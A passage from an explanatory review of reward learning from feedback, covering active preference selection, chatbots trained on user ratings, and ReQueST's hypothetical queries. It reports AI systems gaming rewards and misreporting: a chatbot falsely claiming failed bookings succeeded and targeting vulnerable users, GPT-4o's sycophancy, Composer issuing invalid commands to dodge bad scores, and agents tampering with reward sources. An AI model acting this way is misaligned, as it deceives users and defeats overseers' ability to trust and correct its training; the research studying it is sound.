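Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DeltaUCB or DRTS produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. The paper's claim that these methods need only one-sixth of the labels is based on this result. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full set. Rules designed to find the best answers did badly because they often paired two strong answers, and DPO learned little from comparing them.

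DeltaQwen got the highest fine-tuning score without using a judge. It always labels the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. For this kind of training on common topics, a reliable difference in quality between the two answers seems to matter more than any information from the judge. But the same data produced a poor reward model, and DeltaQwen did much worse when two other training methods replaced DPO. Random selection did well under those methods, though only with large datasets.

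### Random selection as the rival

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection helps when training already uses fresh answers from the current model. The experiments ran DPO on models of up to seven billion parameters with a fixed number of labels. One version chose pairs of answers at random. The other first chose the prompts with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's answers are, and then the pairs with the widest gap in implied score. An answer's implied score depends on how much more probable training has made it than it was in the starting model.

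Active selection brought no consistent gain. With the largest model and three versions of GPT-5 as judges, random selection produced win rates of 55, 58 and 53 percent against the starting model, while active selection produced 49, 52 and 49 percent, hardly any improvement. Results for the smaller models varied with the judge and the task. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

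Active selection did seem to prevent some collapses. In training for harmlessness, Gemma-2B with random selection lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, it gained 0.1 points and lost 0.4, respectively. But each average covers only three runs, and a single run losing 28 points, with the other two unchanged, would produce about the same average loss as the 9.6 points.

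The advantage also disappeared on general instructions. Under one judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with both active and random selection. Under another, the three-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variation between runs in fragile settings, but there is little evidence even for this.

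In one of the collapses, Gemma-2B was trained against a judge specialised in safety. By step 500, its average answer had shrunk from 206 characters to none, yet its win rate had risen above 70 percent. A high win rate can therefore mean little, and better selection of pairs cannot correct a judge that rates empty answers higher.

### What could explain the disagreement

The results conflict partly because the baselines differ. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against a method that collects preferences only on the original model's answers. Oh and colleagues compared against random selection with continuous updating, so their test resembles the last step in the DeepMind comparison, from the online method to the full one. A method could save a lot over the first baseline and little over the second.

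However, the DeepMind experiment found a gain at that last step, and the two selection rules measure different things. The DeepMind rule uses the differences among a hundred scores to estimate what the reward model has yet to learn about the judge. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested uses entropy, which is high whenever a model could word its answer in many ways, even if people would like all of them equally. It also uses the gap in implied scores, which is wide when the model already predicts which answer will win. Their rule discarded prompts with predictable answers, while the DeepMind rule kept every prompt.

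Choosing pairs of answers with a wide predicted gap in quality worked well in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, possibly because the answers came from thirty models of very different sizes, so some were clearly better than others. Sixteen answers from one model are more alike, so a wide predicted gap between two of them may be mostly prediction error.

The systems also differ in how they use a pair once the judge has answered. In the DeepMind method, the answer updates the reward model, which then rescores all sixteen candidates. The language model trains on the chosen pair and on the candidates with the highest and lowest scores, which the judge may never have compared. The method can therefore use uncertain pairs for the judge's comparisons and still train the language model on clear contrasts.

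DPO has to use the same pair both to learn the judge's preferences and to train the language model. A pair of good answers that are close in quality may reveal a lot about the judge but still be poor training data for the model. This would fit the results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where InfoMax did worse than random selection for DPO but not for reward models. The explanation is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments isolated this factor.

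### Harder comparisons and noisier answers

Pairs of answers similar in quality pose the same problem as cases near a cut-off, because selecting for uncertainty tends to pick them and people judge them least reliably. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one judgement identifies the better answer 95 percent of the time if the two are three points apart. Reaching the same reliability takes a majority vote of about eleven judgements if they are one point apart, and about 1,100 if they are a tenth of a point apart.

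Even so, close pairs may be the right ones to ask about. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a learner that has to predict the winner of every pair correctly. If the estimated difference between two answers ranges from two to six points, the range is wide but already shows which answer is better. A range of −0.2 to 0.3 is much narrower, yet either answer could still be the better one. Their algorithms therefore concentrate on pairs whose range includes zero.

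This advice conflicts with *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s because the goals differ. Ranking every pair correctly requires settling the close cases, while a language model can improve a lot from clear ones. Zhao and Jun also assume that every answer follows the preference formula with fixed true scores, so asking the same question repeatedly averages out the noise.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for one departure from the formula. They assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however obvious the choice:

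P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

When two clips are ten points apart, the plain formula puts the chance of someone choosing the worse one at about 1 in 22,000, so a single careless answer would strongly distort the fitted scores. With the allowance, the chance is never below 1 in 20, and such an answer distorts the scores much less.

Christiano and colleagues' results with real people show problems that simulated judges leave out. On most of the robot tasks, a human answer was worth 50 to 100 percent as much as a simulated one. On Atari games, a set of human answers often performed like a simulated set 40 percent smaller. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also suggest that contractors may have made mistakes or disagreed with one another.

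*Asking Easy Questions* tried to account for how hard a question is to answer when choosing which to ask. Its information-gain rule subtracts the person's expected uncertainty from each question's score. Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "About Equal" instead of forcing them to guess. In their simulations, a person facing two options of equal value would give this answer about 46 percent of the time. They tested the rule on 15 people using simulations and 12 using a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by the older volume-removal formula. In both tasks where the researchers asked people which learned behaviour they preferred, people favoured the one learned from the information-gain questions.

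In the simulations, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random choice. Information gain also needs an accurate model of when people make mistakes, and the usual model treats a comparison as hard only if the two options are close in value. It would count choosing between a sound proof and a proof with one hidden flaw as easy, because the two are far apart in value, even though many people could not tell which is which.

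Difficult pairs can also harm training for reasons other than judges' mistakes. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by training models on half of a set of comparisons and checking how badly they predicted the other half. Including the hardest pairs in DPO lowered win rates by 9.4 percent. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent did not help, and they concluded that mislabelling is not the main cause.

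That test rules out that most of these labels were backwards, but many could still have been close to random, since reversing a random label leaves it random. Varying the model's size gives better evidence. A model with three billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64 percent of the pairs, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81 percent. At least some of the hard pairs therefore seem to contain something a larger model can learn, so a selection rule that suits one model may be wrong for another.

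Recent work on human raters also challenges the idea that each comparison has a fixed true answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where people scored nearly identical items at least 15 points apart, and found systematic inconsistencies. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) argues that active learning often relies on simplifying assumptions, such as a single correct label, that rarely hold when people can reasonably differ.

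If half of the raters firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other, a reward model learns that each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Once every member of an ensemble has learned this, their predictions no longer differ and the system stops selecting that comparison. It then treats a real conflict of values the same way as a pair of answers that nobody can tell apart.

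*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's judgement shifts with their current state and what they have already seen. More labels average out independent mistakes, but not a shift that affects many answers in the same direction. Preference datasets usually don't record raters' states or the order in which they saw the items, so such shifts are hard to detect. Selecting comparisons by rule could make the problem worse, because the rule also determines what the rater has seen before each comparison. A long run of close comparisons might tire raters or change their standards in ways that a random mixture would not.

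### When the model misjudges its own ignorance

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty can only be as good as the uncertainty estimate. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on twelve simulated control tasks. Each learner started with eight comparisons and then received answers to 60 questions, chosen either actively or at random. Between 5 and 15 percent of the simulated answers were wrong.

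Active selection helped an ensemble of five networks most, raising its average score for predicting new comparisons by 0.12. Two other methods gained 0.04 and 0.03. Dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it, did not benefit. PreferenceEKF, the method Zhou and Biyik propose, updates a range of plausible reward models after each answer. It gained only 0.01 from active selection, which was not statistically significant. Yet its active version scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble, so even with random questions it would have beaten that ensemble by about 0.04, which suggests that a large gain from selection can partly reflect a weak learner.

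A learner can also estimate its uncertainty accurately and still choose questions that matter little for its task. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that information gain gives equal importance to every unknown part of a reward function, so a robot may ask many questions about a preference that affects only a few of its possible actions. Their method instead chooses questions by how much the answers would improve agreement between the learned and true rewards on what matters later, such as the ranking of behaviours in the place where the robot will work. This improved reward learning for new settings by up to 85 percent, but the designers have to specify in advance what matters.

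Errors that all members of an ensemble share are harder to deal with. If every reward model confidently scores long answers above correct ones, their variance is low and the rule skips the comparisons that would reveal the mistake. In the DeepMind system, the hundred small networks all take as input the same representation of an answer from one large network. If that representation leaves out some feature of the answer, none of them can respond to it. Labeling some randomly chosen comparisons would give the designers a chance to find such errors, but would make somewhat less efficient use of the labels.

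The language model also writes the candidates, so its training affects which answers the judge can be asked to compare. If the language model stops producing a certain kind of answer, no later comparison will test that kind unless the system also asks about synthesised behaviour. This does not in itself reward the language model for avoiding scrutiny, because each answer's training signal comes from the current reward model and does not account for that answer's effect on later queries.

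That separation would be harder to maintain under one of the extensions Asghari and colleagues suggest. They expect future answers to become too complex for people to compare unaided, and propose that an AI frame the comparison, for example by explaining why one answer is better and asking a person to check the explanation. This could help people answer hard questions, but it would also let an AI influence both which comparisons people see and how they see them. Its explanations may persuade people without helping them judge correctly.

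## Chatbots that shape the user ratings they are trained on

A chatbot's replies affect what users do next and how they rate the conversation, and several companies train on those ratings. This is the weakest of the three degrees of choice, because the system has no selection rule and influences its training data only through its ordinary behaviour. Unlike the child in the parent problem, who could rig what it learned by choosing whom to ask, a chatbot cannot choose its users or their questions and has to get a good rating from whoever writes to it.

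### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how badly such training can go wrong. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. The chatbot held a batch of conversations, each one or two exchanges long, and the simulated users scored its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the thumbs-up replies more probable and the thumbs-down replies less probable. The updated chatbot then held the next batch.

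One of the four settings was therapy, in which a user described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drug use and gave high ratings to a chatbot that approved of it. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. The third setting involved users who were undecided about doing something risky, and the fourth involved users with strong political opinions.

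Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely. In the booking setting, users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

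These runs assumed that every user rewards bad advice, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed vulnerable users, who gave high ratings for encouragement, with users who did not. The chatbot saw notes describing the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

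The rarity of vulnerable users offers little protection. Suppose encouragement gains a chatbot one point with a vulnerable user and loses it one point with anyone else. If 2% of conversations are with vulnerable users, a chatbot that cannot tell users apart loses an average of 0.96 points per conversation by encouraging everyone. One that can tell them apart can encourage only the vulnerable users, gaining a point with each and losing nothing with the others, so targeting raises its average score however few they are.

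The cue does not have to mention vulnerability. In one follow-up, half the users were vulnerable, and the notes differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. In another follow-up, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with others.

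### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into every round of training, but even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The same data improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since chatbots trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same as the original model, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off the behaviour.

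Their other remedy was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned blatantly harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge missed much of this even though its instructions included the facts that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

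This kind of filter changes which harmful replies earn a reward. If honest replies still get poor ratings, training keeps favouring the harmful replies that the judge misses. Removing the incentive would require changing the ratings, for instance by telling users about the failed booking before they rate the conversation.

### What simulated users can show

The experiment shows that a chatbot trained in the ordinary way learns to use a harmful strategy when some users reliably reward it. It cannot show how many real users would reward such a strategy, or how strongly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works and risky choices that always turn out well enough to improve later ratings. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of users reward the strategy. But their simulated minority was unusually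 consistent, and real users rate only a few replies, often for reasons unrelated to the advice.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well simulated users can stand in for particular people. They had 530 participants from 52 countries talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots. But it predicted individuals' judgements much less accurately than those people's own earlier choices suggest is possible. The simulated users also raised different topics from the real ones and varied less from one another.

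Small changes to the simulator's instructions can also change the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reran 18 tasks after telling the simulated user to say "please", "thank you" and "sorry" less often, and 11 moved to a different difficulty category. Simulations are therefore better for finding out whether a failure can happen than for estimating how often it will.

### When changing the users pays

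In the therapy setting, the chatbot could get good ratings without changing users. Each conversation contained one reply and one rating, so training favoured replies that suited users as they already were. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, to distinguish it from deeper, more lasting effects on people's preferences.

A system can also improve its results by changing which users or inputs it receives next, as the news recommender does when it drives away unpredictable readers. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm reduces the number of crashes it predicts.

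An incentive to cause a shift may not affect what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" if the system would not learn to cause the shift even with unlimited capacity and experience, and "revealed" if it would. In their two-number test, an outer loop that copied the most successful learners revealed an incentive that was hidden under ordinary training.

In a second test, training on immediate rewards did not always keep the incentive hidden. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by a full point. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5, but an agent that counts only the current round should defect. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to make a change that brings more later.

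Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, without an outer loop, and set them to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that rarely changes its choice mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. In its estimates, the agent then attributes the effect of its previous choice to its current one, so cooperating can look about as good as defecting.

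The simulated news recommender shows what a revealed incentive might do to an audience. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users shown articles they disliked became less likely to return, so some drift was inevitable. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The outer loop increased drift only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, and reduced it in less accurate ones.

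A company can add an outer loop unintentionally. If it tests several versions of a chatbot on real users and keeps the one with the best ratings or the most use, it may favour a version that has made its users easier to please, even if training scored each reply separately. An occasional choice between two versions exerts far less pressure than the loop in these experiments, which compared twenty learners every ten steps. In their simpler tests, Krueger and colleagues found that the loop was more likely to reveal a hidden incentive when it compared more learners or compared them more often.

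### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

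OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably increased the sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable replies.

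OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release of the sycophantic model. The model did well on automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. User approval thus influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, so the user trial could not serve as an independent check on the training. OpenAI later promised that problems with behaviour and personality could block a launch even when user trials go well.

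This account is strong evidence that training on ratings can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. It does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, and OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to change users' preferences.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice people enjoy at first and later regret. But it could also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies people, since Carroll and colleagues proved that planning further ahead can make such a change worthwhile for the system. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a narrower remedy, which is to prevent training from increasing the model's agreement with users' stances while otherwise keeping the model as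 close as possible to what unrestricted training would have produced.

### Hearts, thumbs and goodbyes

The clearest measurements from real users come from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would attach a heart to a reply. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but weighted the hearts reward at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

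| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so the 28 percent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

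The goodbyes are a small real example of a chatbot steering conversations towards the moment when it gets good ratings. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who showed no sign of leaving. It only had to produce farewells that the reward model scored highly, without learning what causes people to leave hearts. Han and colleagues found no repeated goodbyes in the version that gave hearts a smaller weight. They suggest counting hearts only when a reply is also helpful.

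The scarcity of hearts also matters for the 2 percent result. If vulnerable users made up 2 percent of the audience and left hearts at the usual rate, about one message in 50,000 would have a heart from one of them. A million training examples would include only about 20 such hearts, which is a faint signal, but a chatbot with billions of messages would collect tens of thousands or more.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to study whether users gave high ratings to harmful influence in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted against their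 own values on the chatbot's advice, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings can therefore reflect only harms that users notice before they rate.

The comparison cannot show that these users would have preferred the distorting reply to a better one, because each rated only the conversation they had. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed the share that were harmful. The model therefore lacked the strong bias towards harmful replies that the raw user ratings might suggest, but it also did little to screen them out.

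Sycophancy can increase even when the chatbot being trained cannot influence the ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings that participants had given two years earlier to other models' replies. People preferred the resulting chatbots to the original, but those chatbots were also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to form a relationship with the user, because the earlier ratings already favoured these traits.

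Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on any feedback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models rarely abandoned an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. A sycophantic reply is therefore weak evidence about the effect of user ratings unless researchers also test the model from before it was trained on them.

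User comments can do damage even when they aren't used as a reward. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained a model to answer as it would if it had seen a simulated user's comment. The users were friendly, accepted refusals and didn't press the model to comply. Still, compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 31 percent to as much as 55 percent when users commented on the model's own replies, and to as much as 64 percent when they gave general advice beforehand. The training used no ratings, so the rise can't have come from rewarding the model for better ones.

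### Learning from live use

Some developers argue that real users make this kind of training safer because they are harder to fool than a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes this argument about a deployed video recommender. In live tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for training with a reward model. But a recommender could also raise watch time by changing people's tastes, so these results don't show whether it served users better or caused the drift that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

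The company Cursor updates its programming assistant, Composer, from users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the assistant's code became 2.3 percent more likely to stay in users' projects and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 percent. They say that users with work to do are less forgiving than a simulated test, but they found the assistant exploiting flaws in how the company turned responses into rewards.

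A flaw in Cursor's training of Composer let the assistant influence which of its attempts were used for training. Composer issues commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to issue an invalid command and so avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A model that withholds some behaviour during training also shapes its own training data, because an update can reward or penalise only what the model does.

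Another flaw in the reward was that Composer could not lose points for code it had not written. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky ones. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of replies containing an edit would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

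## Asking about imagined behaviour instead of trying it

People who rate a chatbot's replies or compare clips of a robot are judging behaviour that has already happened. Learning from such judgements is harmless in an Atari game, but a car that learned this way would have to leave the road before anyone could rate that as bad. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem, and a learner that picks its own situations can make it worse. Suppose a warehouse robot has driven down every aisle but has never crossed a certain yellow line. A rule that favours unfamiliar situations will send it across, although people may have kept away because there is a drop on the other side.

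If the robot is kept away from the line during training, it learns nothing about the drop and may drive over it on a later job that starts from the other side.

### How ReQueST chooses its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking people about behaviour that never takes place. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), starts by training an environment model, a network that predicts how an episode begins and how each action changes the situation. The training data can come from random actions, and nobody has to answer questions at this stage.

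The system then uses the environment model to make up trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. The networks' average probabilities determine the predicted reward:

predicted reward = P(good) × *R*_good + P(neutral) × *R*_neutral + P(unsafe) × *R*_unsafe

The person labels the dangers, but the designers determine how much risk the agent accepts by choosing the three values of *R*. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues used 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with an 80 percent chance of being good and a 20 percent chance of being unsafe scores −1.2, so the agent will avoid that step if it can score zero by doing nothing. In a car-racing game they used 10, 0 and −1 to keep the agent from driving too timidly, and the same step scores 7.8.

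Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent uses both models to plan its actions and starts work in the actual environment.

Ideally, ReQueST would choose each query so that the answer improves the agent's later performance as much as possible. Calculating that improvement would mean averaging over every trajectory the retrained agent might follow, which is impractical, so ReQueST uses four simpler selection rules and generates a separate trajectory for each.

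| The rule looks for | Purpose | What it showed in the car-racing game |
|---|---|---|
| The most uncertain behaviour, measured by disagreement within the ensemble | Get labels likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| The highest predicted reward | Catch bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
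| The lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of danger and check that the reward model has understood it | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| The most novel behaviour, measured by distance from trajectories already labelled | Cover behaviour that nobody has asked about | The car stays still |

The navigation task shows how the rules work together. The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations that started in the lower left of a square map and ended in a goal region further up and to the right. It wrongly predicted that reward would keep increasing beyond the goal in that direction. The highest-reward rule therefore selected a query in the far upper-right corner, which the simulated user labelled neutral. This label corrected a mistake that the agent would otherwise have exploited. After a few more queries, the highest-reward queries clustered inside the goal,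 the lowest-reward queries inside a trap, and the most uncertain ones along the boundaries of both.

### How realistic an imagined trajectory should be

A search for the most uncertain or most rewarding trajectory can end in nonsense, such as an image that no camera could produce. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

J(τ) is the score from one of the four rules, and p(τ) is the probability that the environment model assigns to the trajectory. The weight λ sets how much realism counts. If one trajectory is a thousand times less probable than another, the natural logarithm of its probability is about 6.9 lower. With λ at 0.1, its J score must be about 0.7 higher for it to become the query. With λ at zero, probability has no effect on which trajectory is chosen.

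If λ is too low, people may see behaviour that they cannot interpret and that the agent will never encounter. If it is too high, the search stays close to ordinary behaviour and misses the unusual cases that make imagined queries useful. The best setting varied between tasks. In car racing, the system did best when every imagined step had to follow the environment model's predictions, and looser settings produced incomprehensible videos. Navigation required a λ of zero because the system had to ask about places the agent could not reach in one realistic step.

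### Results with simulated users

In the navigation task, the agent started far from the trap during training but right beside it in the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines whose questions covered only places the agent actually visited. One baseline acted at random and the other tried to maximise its current estimate of the reward, as in the system of Christiano and colleagues. Both rarely came near the trap in training, so their reward models identified none of the unsafe states, and the agents got caught in the trap in 75 percent of test runs. ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one in training or testing.

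This result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion into the system by hand, so it did not have to learn an environment model. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position on the map, and the simulated user labelled that position correctly. The result therefore shows that asking about unvisited places can prevent accidents, but not that a system can learn to imagine those places accurately. ReQueST also lost its advantage when the agent started in the same place in training and testing, doing no better than the baselines and sometimes worse.

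Car racing was a harder test of using imagined behaviour, because the environment model had to learn from images of random driving. Although the starting conditions were the same in training and testing, ReQueST's final score was at least twice that of the baselines, whose queries were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. Removing the lowest-reward rule reduced performance most, whereas in navigation only removing the uncertainty rule made a difference. On a third task, recognising handwritten digits, the novelty rule helped at first but later kept producing near-duplicate queries.

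A program with access to the true reward function supplied all the labels, so the experiments do not show how well people can judge imagined scenes, particularly ones that look wrong.

### Human labellers at a cliff edge

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward. Touching the blocks could therefore corrupt its training, and the researchers counted any contact as unsafe.

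Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere but avoid the danger. Their 160 hours of play produced about 10 million frames for training the environment model. Labelling 700 imagined clips took one contractor only ten hours. The contractor watched each clip and drew a curve that was high when the agent was close to an apple and at the minimum when it was too close to the edge or a block. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 from the highest-reward and lowest-reward rules. The experiment did not use the uncertainty and novelty rules.

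Rahtz and colleagues also tried simpler labels (good, neutral and unsafe), but agents trained on them struggled to eat even one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A drawn curve, by contrast, gives some information about every frame.

At the cliff edge, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning agent. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Contractors' mistakes caused all of ReQueST's falls during training, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero. The ReQueST agent performed somewhat worse at the task, eating two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three. An agent acting at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

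The comparison was not entirely fair. The standard agent lost one point for each fall and gained one for each apple, so an apple made up for a fall. The agent might have learned caution sooner with a harsher penalty, but it failed to learn the task when the penalty was five or ten points.

When the blocks were present, the standard agent pushed them as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high value, and it barely learned to collect apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Its reward model had learned from people's judgements of imagined clips, so the agent could not raise its reward by moving the blocks.

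### Does the environment model need accidents to learn from?

The main objection to ReQueST is that an environment model can predict only the kinds of events that its data cover. If the model needs footage of falls to predict a fall, something has to fall while the data are being collected, and the method only moves the danger to an earlier stage.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data for the environment model may involve unsafe events, but they reply that one model can serve many tasks. If collecting the data causes 100 minor accidents and the model then helps to train agents for 50 tasks, that averages two accidents per task. This is a good answer when the accident is a car scraping a barrier at low speed, but it fails when a single accident is unacceptable. Reddy and colleagues also suggest learning from safe demonstrations by experts and from records of past failures,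 which exist whether or not anyone trains an agent.

Rahtz and colleagues tested the suggestion about safe demonstrations. They deleted every contractor episode that contained a fall or a touched block, retrained the environment model, and collected new labels on clips from the retrained model. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. Training the environment model therefore did not require examples of accidents. Episodes in which people walked near the edge were enough, because contractors gave the minimum score as soon as an imagined agent came too close, and the agent learned to keep its distance.

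This solution requires nearly dangerous situations in which people can recognise what is about to happen. Rahtz and colleagues give an example that lacks them, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor and only the opening of the gripper separates safety from disaster. The environment model might learn from plastic cups what dropping does and apply this to porcelain, or the agent might stay so close to demonstrated behaviour that it never considers letting go. Neither would always work. For instance, the blocks stood between the agent and the apples, so the agent had to learn to steer around them.

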